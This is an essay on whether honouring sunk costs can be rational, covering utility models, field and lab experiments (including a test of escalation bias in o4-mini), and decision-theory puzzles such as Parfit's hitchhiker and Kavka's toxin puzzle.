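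On Doody's account, the cases differ in whether carrying on can hide diachronic misfortune, his term for ending up worse off than you could have been. Other people can't see the woman's mood, so if she goes to the opera, her behaviour fits a story in which she wanted to see it all along and nothing went wrong. If she stays at home, everyone can see that she would have been better off keeping the $100. The camper can't hide the weather, and wearing the coat only draws attention to the lost bet. Doody cites several studies that found a weaker sunk-cost effect when experimenters made it clear that investing more would be worse than never having begun. This fits his account, though he calls the evidence scant.

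To explain why anyone should care about such a story, Doody suggests that social evolution led people to want a flattering one for its own sake. People depend on cooperation and look for partners who succeed, so those who hid their failures tended to do better. The desire now persists apart from that benefit, much as people enjoy sweetness even when a sweetener has no calories. Someone with this desire goes to the opera because she values the story itself, not as a calculated move to protect her reputation, so the story can enter her utility function directly.

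The desire fits a clear-sighted maximiser less well. Doody counts the person telling the story as part of its audience, but grants that someone aware of wanting to hide a misfortune may find it impossible to believe that none occurred. An agent that knows its own utility function and remembers its options could deceive other people about the evening, but it is hard to see how it could deceive itself.

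Economists have modelled a similar motive. *Rationalizing the Past* (Eyster, 2002) starts with a family that paid $40 for basketball tickets. The game is worth $80 to the family, but driving there in a snowstorm costs the equivalent of $100. Skipping the game gives a payoff of −40, and attending gives −60. Eyster adds a taste for consistency, meaning that the family dislikes any gap between its payoff and the best it could have got by choosing differently in the past, given what it does now. If the family skips the game, it would have saved $40 by not buying the tickets, so the gap is 40. If it attends, it needed the tickets, so the gap is zero. With weight α on the payoff and β on the gap, skipping is worth −40α − 40β and attending is worth −60α. The family drives through the snow whenever β is more than half of α.

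The result depends on how one describes the family's action. The family could stay at home without tickets, but if the action is "staying at home with tickets in hand", it requires tickets and there is no gap to close. Eyster, Li and Ridout raise this problem in *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (2021) and replace the comparison. Their agent can adopt any preference from a limited set of plausible ones, called rationales, and wants its whole course of action to look as good as possible by that preference.

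In their version, Bob pays $100 for a ticket, truly values the game at 180 and loses 200 by driving through the snow. His payoff is −100 if he stays at home and −120 if he goes. As a rationale, he can claim to value the game at anything from 0 to 400. If he stays at home, no rationale makes buying the ticket look better than keeping the money. If he goes, the purchase looks right as long as he claims to value the game at 300 or more. Let γ be the weight he puts on justifying himself. Staying is then worth −100 in total and going is worth −120 × (1 − γ), so he goes if γ is more than one sixth. For example, going is worth −90 when γ is one quarter.

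The model also includes cases in which past costs don't affect Bob's choice. If he got the ticket free and lost $100 on an unexpectedly high utility bill, he has no decision to justify and stays at home, like the woman who got her ticket by accident. If he bought a financial option for $100 and would lose another $20 by exercising it in a snowstorm, he lets it expire, because no plausible rationale involves preferring less money to more.

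Whether Bob is an outcome-maximising agent depends on how he decided to buy the ticket. In the model's standard versions, he chooses by his true preferences at first and by the mixture later, so he doesn't follow one fixed function. Eyster and colleagues also describe an "empathetic sophisticate", who foresees the later motive and already cares about it when he buys. This kind of buyer maximises one function throughout if outcomes include the options he passed up, since those determine how much he has to justify. If outcomes leave those options out, he may appear to reverse his preferences. Eyster shows that someone with a taste for consistency can choose x over y given one set of first options and y over x given another, which violates a basic condition economists place on rational choice.

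### Whether an added goal changes the subject

Doody worries that this argument might be a bait-and-switch. If someone offers you a fortune to poke yourself in the eye, doing so becomes rational, but that doesn't show it was sensible all along. Similarly, the opera buyer may be going to the opera to gain an extra 5, not because of the $100. Doody cites Steele, who distinguishes wanting to finish what one has started from honouring sunk costs.

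Doody replies that the payment is more closely tied to the goal here than in his example of the exploding tickets. We can easily imagine a bought ticket that isn't wired to a bomb, but he thinks we can't imagine someone deliberately paying for an opera ticket and then skipping the opera without thereby revealing a misfortune. There is a similar distinction in the formula from the opera case. A bomb belongs in w(future), since someone who had found a wired ticket rather than bought it would also have to go. The value of using a ticket one bought belongs in m, which can't be determined from a description of the future alone.

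*sunk cost fallacy* presents Kelly's answer as a dilemma about how to define honouring sunk costs. On a wide definition, anyone who is more inclined to continue because of a past investment honours sunk costs. This is common, but it includes people who redeem past sacrifices, and they needn't be irrational. A narrow definition excludes anyone with an independent preference for finishing what has been begun. Honouring sunk costs may then always be irrational, but standard examples, such as the argument for staying in Vietnam, no longer count. Crooked Timber therefore reads Kelly as defending actions that people usually describe as honouring sunk costs, more than the honouring itself.

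The dilemma works against the claim that every such action is a fallacy, but it doesn't show that everyone who uses an unwanted ticket is acting rationally. A woman who places no value on using what she paid for, but goes anyway, has chosen an option worth 6 over one worth 10. Doody grants that the business textbooks are right about someone whose main aim is to make money. People also make mistakes about past costs. Eyster cites a survey in which many MIT students would have switched to a meal plan with a lower average price but a higher price for each further meal, mistakenly believing this would save money.

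### Whether any behaviour at all would count

If outcomes can include facts about the past, any pattern of behaviour, however erratic, can be described as maximising expected utility. We can assign a utility of 1 to every course of events in which the agent follows the pattern and 0 to every other. Following the pattern then has an expected utility of 1, which is the maximum. Even a man who abandons work on his boat every Tuesday and resumes it every Wednesday maximises a utility function defined this way. This is the tautology that Hammond acknowledged.

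The philosopher John Broome, as quoted by Kauppinen, holds that it is not rational to prefer one alternative to another unless they differ in some good or bad respect. Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss may therefore count as a different outcome from her getting it because her mother picked her, since fairness is a good, but finishing a boat on a Wednesday may not count as a different outcome from finishing it on a Tuesday unless the day matters for some reason. Kauppinen applies this limit to concert tickets. Under ordinary decision theory, someone could rationally prefer seeing the worse band and having used their ticket, and would then be irrational to go to the better band. He concludes that the theory needs a standard for which preferences people have good reason to hold.

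Broome's limit excludes the man with the Tuesday rule, but it requires someone to judge which differences are really good or bad, whereas the definition of an outcome-maximising agent leaves the ranking to the agent. Kelly would admit redemption and Kauppinen would admit only some of it, so the limit won't settle the opera case until they agree about value. Doody adds, independently of that dispute, that fine enough distinctions can make almost anyone's preferences formally coherent, but the person may then seem to care about things that others find hard to understand, and become harder to predict.

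Another reply is to look for the same preference in other choices. Eyster and colleagues prove that an agent's choices, over a rich enough range of problems with lotteries, reveal both its true utility function and its rationales, apart from the arbitrary choice of scale. An observer therefore doesn't have to guess them from Bob's one trip through the snow. The rationales do have to be limited, because, as Eyster and colleagues point out, their theory would add nothing if Bob could adopt a "stoic" rationale that is indifferent between all courses of action and so justifies whatever he does.

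The opera buyer's case gives a simpler way to tell a bonus from a penalty. Her choice on the night fits a bonus of 5 for using a ticket she bought, which makes going worth 11 and staying at home 10. It fits a penalty of 5 for wasting the ticket equally well, since going is then worth 6 and staying at home 5. Her choices would differ if she had no ticket and was offered one for tonight, when she already knows she isn't in the mood, at a price equivalent to half a unit of utility. With the bonus, buying and going is worth 6 + 5 − 0.5 = 10.5, compared with 10 for staying at home, so she buys a ticket to an opera she doesn't want to see just to get the bonus for using it. With the penalty, buying and going is worth 5.5, so she stays at home without a ticket for 10.

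## Persistence that only looks like sunk-cost reasoning

An agent that cares only about the future can behave much like the opera buyer, who uses her ticket because she values something about the past. It can even persist more firmly the more it has spent. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that this is often rational, because past spending can carry information, affect a reputation, or leave less money and time for anything else. Doody's test detects no sunk-cost reasoning in these cases if we hold the agent's beliefs, reputation and remaining resources fixed.

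### Past spending as evidence

Suppose a plumber is looking for a leak that is equally likely to be in any of ten sections of pipe. Opening a section costs 1, and repairing the leak is worth 6. She will have to open 5.5 sections on average, so the job is worth 0.5 at the start, and she would drop it for another job worth 2. But if she has opened six sections and found nothing, the leak must be in one of the other four. She now expects to open 2.5 more, so carrying on is worth 3.5 and she turns the other job down. She becomes more committed with each failure, but a second plumber who took over with her notes would make the same choice.

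Failure can also count against continuing, as the overrun on the boat did. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an old engine is beyond repair, and that if it isn't, each attempt to restart it works half the time. The first attempt has a 25% chance of success. After three failures, the engine is probably beyond repair, and a fourth attempt has only about a 6% chance. In a passage quoted in the essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, McAfee and colleagues use "hazard" for the chance that the next bit of spending will finish a project. In their model, the amount already spent is irrelevant only if the hazard is constant, as it is for someone throwing a die until it lands on six.

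They add that a large loss may reveal that a project's results vary more than the agent thought. This can be a reason to stay a little longer, because an agent that is free to quit later can continue if the results turn out well and leave if they don't. Someone five years from retirement may also be right to stay in a career she wouldn't choose again at twenty, because she has little time left to make learning a new trade worthwhile. The same essay reports Felix Hoeffler's suggestion that persistence helps people learn, because someone who drops every project when a better one comes along never finds out what a finished one is worth.

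### Past spending as a reminder

An agent may remember what it paid but forget why. Baliga and Ely (2011), in *Mnemonomics*, give the example of a developer who has documents for everything he has spent on an apartment complex, but only memories of the returns he expected. He can infer from the bills that he once expected a lot in return, because he wouldn't have spent so much otherwise. An executive who takes over a project without knowing everything its planners knew can make the same inference from what they spent.

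In Baliga and Ely's model, an investor estimates a project's value, pays a first cost to start it, then learns the second cost and decides whether to finish. If he has forgotten the value, he should finish whenever the second cost is less than the average value of the projects he would have started at that first cost. A higher first cost makes him choosier about what to start, so it raises this average and makes him more willing to finish. They call this the Concorde effect, named for the supersonic airliner that Britain and France kept funding after they knew it would be unprofitable.

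A high initial cost can also suggest that later costs will be high. If drilling has been expensive, extracting the oil may be too, which should make the investor less willing to finish. Baliga and Ely call this the pro-rata effect. They cite a survey in which petroleum geologists were less likely to support continuing an exploration when the company had drilled more dry wells.

Baliga and Ely tested the memory explanation on 100 MBA students. Each project was worth 7 or 12, cost 1 or 6 to start, and cost 1 or 10 to finish, with even odds in each case. The students first decided which of 20 projects to start, then which of those to finish. At the second stage, the screen still showed the project's value in some rounds. In others it showed both 7 and 12, and the students had to remember which was right.

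A student who has forgotten whether her project is worth 7 or 12 can infer that it is worth 12 if she remembers paying 6 to start it, because a project worth 7 can't make a profit at that price. She should therefore pay 10 to finish. If she remembers paying only 1, she can't infer the value. The project is then worth 9.5 on average, so she should not pay 10. The table shows the share of projects students finished when finishing cost 10.

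| What the student knew | Had paid 1 to start | Had paid 6 to start |
|---|---|---|
| The value was 12 | 90% (118 of 131) | 58% (46 of 80) |
| The value was 7 or 12 | 34% (71 of 210) | 43% (40 of 94) |

Giving up in the top row is a mistake, because paying 10 to receive 12 is always worthwhile. Many students who had paid 6 seem to have added it to the 10 and given up. Baliga and Ely suggest that this is a habit from situations in which a large first bill is a sign of more to come. The effect reverses in the bottom row, as their theory predicts. That difference of 9 percentage points is not statistically significant by itself, but the 41-point swing between the rows is.

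An agent with complete and reliable records has no use for this inference. It can look up what it expected.

### Reputation

A builder who finishes a job at a loss of 10 may gain 15 in later contracts, because clients trust people who finish what they start. Marginal Revolution gives this kind of reason for honouring sunk costs, that you may want others to see you as constant and reliable, or at least not as wasteful. A manager may also keep a failing project going because cancelling it would reveal that he chose badly. That can be best for his career but bad for the company, so whether it maximises utility depends on whose utility we mean.

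Past costs matter here only because other people know about them and will react. Baliga and Ely report an experiment by Theo Offerman and Jan Potters in which competing firms that had paid to enter a market passed on part of this cost in their prices, while a monopolist with the same kind of cost did not. If firms misunderstood sunk costs, the monopolist should have made the same mistake, so the competitors' pricing looks strategic. Rivals who expect each other to price this way can keep prices high without an agreement.

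### Self-control

According to the Prindle Institute, Nozick argued that people can use their tendency to honour sunk costs to counter another weakness, the tendency to act against their considered judgement. For example, a man decides on Friday that he ought to go to an exercise class on Saturday. He rates going at 10 and staying in bed at 7, but knows that on Saturday morning going will seem worth only 5. If he pays in advance, and hating to waste the money adds 3, going will seem worth 8, more than staying in bed, and he will get up.

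In his reply to Nozick, Steele argues that Nozick's criticisms of the sunk-cost doctrine fail. An economist can accept the example without giving up the doctrine. Paying on Friday is sensible because of its effect on what the man will do on Saturday, which is still in the future. This shows that it is useful to be someone who is moved by the thought "I have already paid", but not that the thought is a good reason on Saturday.

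An outcome-maximising agent doesn't need this trick. Its ranking doesn't change overnight, so if on Friday it prefers to attend Saturday's class and it learns nothing new, it will go even if it hasn't paid. It could still use the trick on other people, by charging students a deposit so that they turn up to a free course.

### Persistence as punishment

The website Reducing Suffering suggests that sticking with a bad choice can teach someone to choose more carefully. Its main example is Veronica, a vegan who is too shy to ask about the menu and receives a plate of prawns. The restaurant won't take it back and nobody else will eat it, so she treats the harm as a sunk cost and eats the meal. This makes the best of the situation, but she has barely suffered for her carelessness, because most of the harm fell on the prawns. If she had to go hungry and order again, she might ask next time.

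Someone who makes herself sit through a bad film may learn to read reviews before choosing the next one. If she loses 2 units of utility to boredom by staying, but avoids a later mistake that would lose her 5, she is right to stay. We accept similar reasoning about crime. Prison can't undo the harm, but if a state treated every crime as a sunk cost and punished none, the threat of prison would not deter anyone.

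The essay is cautious about the idea that sitting through a bad film teaches people to choose better. Losing the price of the ticket may be punishment enough, and going home to do an unpleasant chore would teach the same lesson and get something done. The argument is also about creatures who learn by suffering, so an agent that can note "read the reviews first" and act on it gains nothing by staying for the second half of the film.

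### Theatre tickets, ski trips and TV dinners

These explanations make it hard to tell from behaviour alone whether someone is honouring sunk costs. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) reports the best-known field experiment. The first 60 people to ask for a season ticket at Ohio University's theatre were randomly charged $15 (the normal price), $13 or $8. Arkes and Blumer excluded six who were buying as couples and counted how many tickets the other 54 used. Over the first five plays, full-price buyers used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 in the $13 group and 3.29 in the $8 group. Over the last five, the averages were 2.28, 1.84 and 2.18, which did not differ significantly.

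Random pricing removes a problem that affects many field studies. As Baliga and Ely point out, people who pay more for something usually expect more from it, so they may use it more even if they ignore what they paid. Here everyone had asked for a ticket before learning of any discount. But the experiment doesn't exclude the memory explanation, since someone who recalls paying $15 might infer that she had been keen. The statistical evidence is also fairly weak. The differences in the first half are significant only on one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction, and price had no significant overall effect across the season.

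In a questionnaire, Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine that they had mistakenly bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and a $50 ski trip to Wisconsin for the same weekend, and that they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more. Thirty-three students chose Michigan and twenty-eight chose Wisconsin. When the researchers repeated the question with other groups, about a third chose Michigan, and students whose economics course had covered sunk costs chose it about as often as the rest.

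One of Arkes and Blumer's own follow-ups casts doubt on whether this was a mistake. They asked another group of students to imagine winning a free trip and choosing between the same two destinations at the same prices. Although these students had paid nothing and so had no sunk cost to honour, 44 chose Michigan and 42 chose Wisconsin. Perhaps many took the higher price as a sign of a better trip, despite what the question said about enjoyment. Arkes and Blumer used this version to test whether having one's own money at stake strengthens the effect, but I think it works better as a control for the original question.

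The largest effect came from a story about an airline company that has spent 90% of a $10 million budget on a plane invisible to radar when a rival launches a better and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10%. When the company had not yet started, only 10 of 60 said they would spend $1 million on such a plane. The first group may have been picturing a $10 million plane and the second a $1 million one, so Arkes and Blumer raised the second budget to $10 million. Again, 10 of 60 said they would spend it, but they were now deciding whether to spend ten times as much as the first group.

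*Dollars, Sense, and Sunk Costs* (Northcraft and Wolf, 1984) describes how past spending changes the expected return on the remaining costs, as it did for the man who needed only 30 more to finish his boat. Donald Conlon and Howard Garland later studied business students, varying past spending and closeness to completion separately. They found that the students invested more in projects nearer completion, but found no effect of past spending.

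Students who imagined having already invested in the plane also gave it a higher chance of financial success, 41% compared with 34%. Arkes and Blumer couldn't tell whether this optimism caused the decision to continue or resulted from it.

Their clearest case involves two identical TV dinners, one bought for $3 and the other for $5. A guest cancels when both are hot, and you can eat only one. Among 89 students, 66 had no preference, 21 chose the $5 dinner and 2 chose the $3 one. The price can't be evidence of quality, nobody's reputation is at stake, and there is nothing left to pay. But choosing the $5 dinner makes the outcome no worse. A maximiser that is indifferent between them may pick either, so using the price to break the tie doesn't violate its rule.

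The business school IESE summarises a related defence of sticking to a choice, by Shlomi Sher, Johannes Müller-Trede and Craig McKenzie. They argue that people's preferences are sometimes incomplete, meaning that neither option is better but the two aren't equally good either. Keeping to the first choice then at least makes a person's behaviour consistent. An outcome-maximising agent assigns a number to every outcome, so it can rank two options equally, but its preferences are never incomplete.

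### Mice, rats and people who wait

For a long time, the evidence suggested that animals didn't honour sunk costs. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes an account of an experiment by Dario Maestripieri and Enrico Alleva on mother mice defending their litters against an intruder. Some mothers had raised four pups from birth, while others had raised eight until the researchers removed four a few hours before the test. The second group had invested much more, yet both groups defended their four pups about equally. Mothers who still had eight fought harder, which suggests that the mice were responding to what they stood to lose.

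In 2018 Brian Sweis and colleagues reported the opposite in a different task. According to Smithsonian Magazine, they put 32 hungry mice, and later 10 rats, in a maze called Restaurant Row, which had four food counters. Each animal had an hour in the maze. At each counter a tone signalled how long the animal would have to wait for food, and it could leave even after accepting an offer. Human volunteers waited for entertaining videos instead. In all three species, subjects who had already waited longer were less likely to give up, even when the remaining wait was the same.

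Comparing cases with the same time left rules out the explanation that the animals stayed because they were nearly finished. The animals could also tell from the tone how long remained, so the time they had already waited gave them no further evidence about it. Protecting a business reputation can't explain the persistence of mice in a maze either.

A difference in how much the animals want the food could still produce the result. Suppose that on half of all visits a mouse is keen and never leaves, and on the other half it is lukewarm and has an even chance of leaving in every five seconds. In the first five seconds, 25% of the mice leave. After ten seconds most of the lukewarm ones have gone, and only 10% of the remaining mice leave in the next five, even though none of them takes account of how long it has waited. Other neuroscientists have raised an objection of this kind, and members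 of the original team have replied that the effect changes between versions of the task.

The abstract quoted in MindBlog's *When persistence doesn't pay* (2018) reports that, unexpectedly, time already spent affected persistence only after the subject had initially decided to accept. A second of hesitation uses up as much of the hour as a second of waiting, so the animals can't simply have been reacting to lost time.

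### Staw's investment task, with people and with a language model

In Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), 240 business students played an executive dividing research money between two divisions of a company. Some made the first investment themselves and others inherited it, and it turned out either well or badly. Students committed the most money to the original division when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly, a pattern psychologists call escalation of commitment.

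The company had spent the same amount whether students chose the division themselves or inherited the investment, so the cost alone can't explain why those who chose committed more. The students who chose had found reasons to believe in their division, which the others lacked, and might reasonably have gone on believing them. Or they may have wanted to avoid looking foolish. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, found that making bad results less threatening was among the most effective ways to stop people from persisting, which fits a wish to protect oneself.

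In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave the same task to o4-mini, an OpenAI language model. The first decision concerned $10 million and the second $20 million. They ran each of the four conditions 500 times and recorded how much of the $20 million went to the division that had received the first investment.

| Who made the first investment | After a bad result | After a good result |
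|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

After a bad result, o4-mini gave slightly less to the failing division when it had chosen that division itself, the reverse of the human pattern. However, the prompt for that condition also included a warning that senior managers were watching and that the executive's job depended on sound judgement, whereas Staw's students had only written their names on each page. The warning may have made the model more careful, so the gap of about half a million dollars can't be attributed to responsibility alone. Staw's experiment is also famous, and o4-mini may have learned the sensible answer from its training data.

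In a second study, the model advised a vice-president who wanted to put more money into a division that had done badly. It supported the plan in none of 500 runs. But it also supported only 5.6% of plans to put more money into a division that had done well, which is hard to reconcile with the first study.

Results changed when two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages before deciding. As equal partners, they escalated in 249 of 251 runs (99.2%). When one was in charge and the other only advised, they escalated in 115 of 249 (46.2%). All these runs followed a bad first result for which the model was responsible, so they don't show whether a pair would have favoured the same division without that history. The reported allocations are also inconsistent. Barkett and colleagues give average shares for one of the divisions of 0.992 with equal partners and 0.462 with one copy in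 charge, which are identical to the escalation rates. These average about 0.73 across all runs, but the paper gives an overall share of 0.487.

In the fourth study, the model played a finance executive who had championed a declining division for more than twenty years. He was getting divorced, had a child's college fees to pay, feared for his job, and held stock options tied to the division. Over 2,000 runs, the model gave the division an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget, and at least 60% in nearly every run.

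Barkett and colleagues treat this as strong escalation, but the stock options are a reason to invest that has nothing to do with the past. An executive who joined yesterday with the same options would also gain if the division recovered. The study doesn't test that case, or a version without the personal pressures. It compares the average with an even split, which doesn't show what the model would have done without the twenty years.

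*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which are all older than o4-mini, so it doesn't bring the evidence up to date. Irrelevant cues shifted the models' answers by an average of 2.7 to 7.7 points on a 100-point scale, but these averages pool sunk costs with three other biases, such as being swayed by an arbitrary starting number. Instructions meant to reduce the biases slightly lowered accuracy on these questions.

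## Whether a maximiser keeps its promises and plans

An outcome-maximising agent can easily keep to most of its plans, such as going to Saturday's exercise class, but it has trouble keeping to plans whose benefit comes before their cost. Once the agent has the benefit, nothing it does can take that benefit away, so only the cost affects its choice.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) describes a man whose car breaks down at midnight in a desert. The only other driver is a stranger. The man offers her a large reward for a lift, but he can't pay until he gets home. He never does anything he believes will be worse for him, and paying once he is home would be worse for him, so he knows he wouldn't do it. He is also a hopeless liar, because a blush or his tone of voice gives him away. The driver can see that he wouldn't pay, and he spends the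 night in the desert.

Later writers changed the stakes from an uncomfortable night to death. Suppose rescue is worth 1,000,000 to the traveller, payment costs 100, and the driver rescues only people she predicts will pay. Once in town, the traveller would have 999,900 if he paid and 1,000,000 if he refused, so he would refuse. The driver predicts this and drives on, and he gets 0. The value of the rescue is part of both totals, so it doesn't affect his choice in town. The 60 already spent on the boat had no effect for the same reason.

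Deciding in the desert that he will pay would save the man's life, but Parfit argues that he can't make this decision, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he won't do. To decide to pay, the man would have to believe that he sometimes acts against his own interests, and he knows that he never does.

The online article *Parfit's Hitchhiker* points out that a driver who is fairly good at reading faces, with no supernatural powers, could create the same problem. With the figures above, being a person who pays is worthwhile if it raises the chance of rescue by more than one in 10,000. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) considers a driver who picks up 30% of the people who would refuse to pay. If death counts as a loss of 1,000,000, a refuser has an expected loss of 700,000. The fee in that version is 1,000, so even if the driver picks up only 31% of the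 people who would pay, their expected loss is lower, at 690,310.

### The toxin puzzle

In Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention at midnight. If you pass, the money will be in your account by morning, and you may keep it whether or not you drink.

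Most people would happily be ill for a day for a million dollars. But by the afternoon the money has either arrived or not, and drinking can only make you ill. If you see this at midnight, you expect not to drink, so you don't intend to. Planning to change your mind later doesn't help, because then you don't really intend to drink. The contract also forbids outside help, such as hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink, or a hypnotist to implant the intention.

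Kavka concludes that we control our intentions only partly. An intention is a disposition to act based on reasons for the act. A reward for having the intention isn't a reason for the act, much as a reward for believing it is raining isn't evidence of rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* calls such situations "autonomous benefit cases", because the benefit comes only from forming the intention.

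The toxin puzzle is useful alongside the hitchhiker case because it involves no obligation to another person. Many people feel that the traveller ought to pay, but they may be responding only to the fact that he gave his word to someone who saved his life. Nobody is let down if you don't drink the toxin, so if drinking it is rational, gratitude and honesty can't explain why.

### Four ways of relating a plan to a later choice

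A naive agent picks whatever plan looks best at the moment, without considering whether it will follow through. A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and picks the best plan it would actually carry out. A resolute agent, in McClennen's sense, carries out the plan it settled on at the start.

An updateless agent chooses a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation it might meet. It judges each policy as it would have before observing anything, and it keeps to that judgement after it learns which situation it is in. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) argues that to act as it would ideally have committed itself to act, an agent has to choose between policies instead of single actions, and it has to stop conditioning on its observations when it judges them.

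| Agent | In the desert | What it would do in town | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Sincerely plans to pay | Recalculate and refuse | 0 |
| Sophisticated | Foresees that it would refuse | Refuse | 0 |
| Resolute | Plans to pay | Pay | 999,900 |
| Updateless | Finds that a policy of paying does best | Pay | 999,900 |

The naive agent's result depends on what the driver can detect. If she can only tell whether a promise is sincere, she will rescue this agent, because it means what it says. It will then change its mind in town and end up with the full 1,000,000, more than any of the others. This works only while the agent wrongly expects to keep its promise, and after one such trip it has good evidence that it won't. A driver who predicts behaviour would not have rescued it even the first time.

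The sophisticated agent correctly predicts that it would refuse to pay, so it dies unless it can bind itself in advance. Suppose a lawyer charges 20 for a contract that would make refusing cost more than 100. The agent signs, pays both people, and finishes with 999,880. A resolute agent pays without needing the contract and finishes with 20 more. McClennen builds his case for resolute choice on examples with this structure. In *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), a chapter of his book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, a sophisticated chooser hires an entrepreneur for a modest fee, although he could have done better, however events turned out, by acting as his own agent for free. McClennen (1993) similarly objects in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* that the standard theory of rational choice lets people treat a rule only as a maxim, never as a real constraint,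 so they have to settle for second best.

Resolute and updateless agents behave alike here, but they can act differently in other cases. *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, describes a perfect predictor called Omega that finds you near death in the desert. It saves you only if it predicts that you will give it one cent after you recover. Omega doesn't ask you for a promise, and if you were unconscious throughout, you never made a plan either, so a resolute agent has no commitment to keep. An updateless agent still pays the cent, because a policy of paying is plainly worth having when judged from before the accident.

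### Which of them is maximising

The definition of an outcome-maximising agent leaves open whether it chooses between actions or between policies. With the same utility function, an agent that chooses between actions keeps the 100 once it is in town, because keeping it is worth more than giving it away, while one that chooses between policies pays.

In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend an agent that pays the driver. Their theory treats a decision as the output of a fixed procedure, and the driver in effect ran the same procedure when she predicted what the traveller would do. So when the traveller imagines refusing, he should also imagine that she predicted the refusal and left him behind. Under the more familiar causal decision theory, he should imagine changing only his action and whatever it causes. Refusing now can't cause the driver to have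 left him in the desert an hour ago, so he refuses.

This requires the traveller, safely in town, to take seriously a possibility that he can see didn't happen. He must also work out what would follow if a fixed procedure gave an output that it logically cannot give. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory account of this kind of reasoning, and they call that the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory. They reply that people do it fairly well in practice when they think about how others will predict them.

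They also argue from commitment. An agent that reasons causally would choose to bind itself in advance to pay, and they think that if it is rational to bind yourself to do something, it is rational to act as though you had. They make the same argument about a version of Newcomb's problem, another puzzle about being predicted. Some causal decision theorists agree that it is rational to bind yourself if you can, but think it is also rational to keep the money if you are not bound.

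### What the resolute chooser gives up

McClennen's resolute agent gives up separability. It hands a driver 100 because of a plan it made earlier, whereas a stranger who woke up in town with the same choice would keep the money.

The opera buyer also violates separability, but only through her ranking of outcomes, so going is still her favourite option on the night. The resolute traveller doesn't value having kept to his plan. He ranks keeping the money above paying, and he pays anyway. His choice therefore conflicts with the definition of a maximiser as an agent that always picks its highest-ranked option, while hers does not.

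According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, McClennen wants a plan that the agent can defend both when making it and when carrying it out. Coordinating with oneself over time saves resources that the agent values at both points, such as the lawyer's 20. So in town, the resolute traveller can say that he ends up with 999,900, whereas he would have ended up with 0 if he were someone who recalculates. The critic answers that 0 is no longer possible, and that the traveller is choosing 999,900 when he could have 1,000,000.

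Parfit illustrates this point with a story. You live on a desert island as the slave of a man with a bomb. He always carries out his threats, even when doing so is terrible for him, and neither of you can deceive the other. You turn yourself into someone who always ignores threats. This is sensible, because he would now gain nothing by threatening you, and your slavery ends. One day he forgets that you have changed and threatens to blow up the island unless you give him a coconut. You ignore the threat, and he sets off the bomb, killing you both.

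Parfit thinks that acquiring the disposition was rational but refusing the coconut was not. A disposition can be worth having overall even if some of the acts it produces are mistakes. If so, the fact that reliable payers survive deserts doesn't show that handing over the 100 is rational when the time comes. A theory of rationality might also be true even if it implies that people should stop believing it. Parfit sees no reason to assume that the true theory must imply that people should believe it.

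A defender of policies could accept the story and reply that the risk of a forgetful master was there from the start, and was small compared with a lifetime of slavery. On this view, if you can't ignore threats in general without ignoring this one, dying over a coconut is the unlucky result of a good bet. But this defends only the policy, which Parfit never denied was good. He is assessing the act, so it is hard to see how another example could settle the disagreement.

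In *Advice for the Steady*, Johanna Thoma (2017) finds a related difficulty in arguments about temptation. A person might plan to save for retirement, then for one afternoon prefer to spend the money. If a rational choice is one that satisfies her preferences at the time, spending is rational, however useful it would be to be a person who resists. If a rational choice is one that satisfies her more basic desires, the afternoon's preference may misrepresent them. She then has an ordinary reason to resist, and in most cases doesn't need a separate argument for acting against her preferences. This second possibility offers the traveller little help, because his utility function is fixed and his preference for keeping the 100 represents it accurately.

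The toxin puzzle has produced the same dispute. McClennen and David Gauthier both tried to solve it through the connection between rationally forming an intention and rationally carrying it out. Alfred Mele criticises both attempts in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (1996).

### An agent that dislikes breaking promises

*Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* argues that natural selection works like Omega, letting through only minds that will accept some losses without a future benefit to themselves, and that people experience the result as morality. A commenter objects that humans don't need an unusual decision rule to get out of the desert. Evolution could have given them an aversion to breaking promises and faces that make them bad at lying, and ordinary utility theory would then be enough.

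Suppose the traveller's utility function subtracts 150 for breaking a promise. Once he is in town, refusing to pay is now worth 999,850 to him, while paying is worth 999,900. He can foresee this in the desert, so he promises sincerely and the driver takes him. He is a sophisticated chooser with a history-based utility function, and he picks his highest-ranked option at every step. The 150 might be the pain of guilt, which would then guarantee his good conduct.

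This traveller keeps his promise only if the fee is low enough, though. If the driver asks for 200, he would break it, so she leaves him where he is. A resolute or updateless agent would pay almost anything short of the full value of the rescue. The traveller would also die waiting for Omega to rescue him, since he never makes Omega a promise. These differences give an observer some way to tell the two kinds of agent apart, although they look identical when the fee is 100.

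A maximiser also cannot acquire the aversion to breaking promises when it turns out to be useful. A traveller who lacked it would take a pill to gain it, but he would then have a different utility function. An agent whose utility function is fixed can have the aversion only if it has cared about promises from the start.

### Promises between utilitarians

So far the traveller has cared mostly about himself. A utilitarian traveller, who wants the best results for everyone, may not pay either. Back in town, he may notice that a hospital would do more good with the 100 than the driver would. A driver who wants her fee therefore has no more reason to trust him than to trust an egoist.

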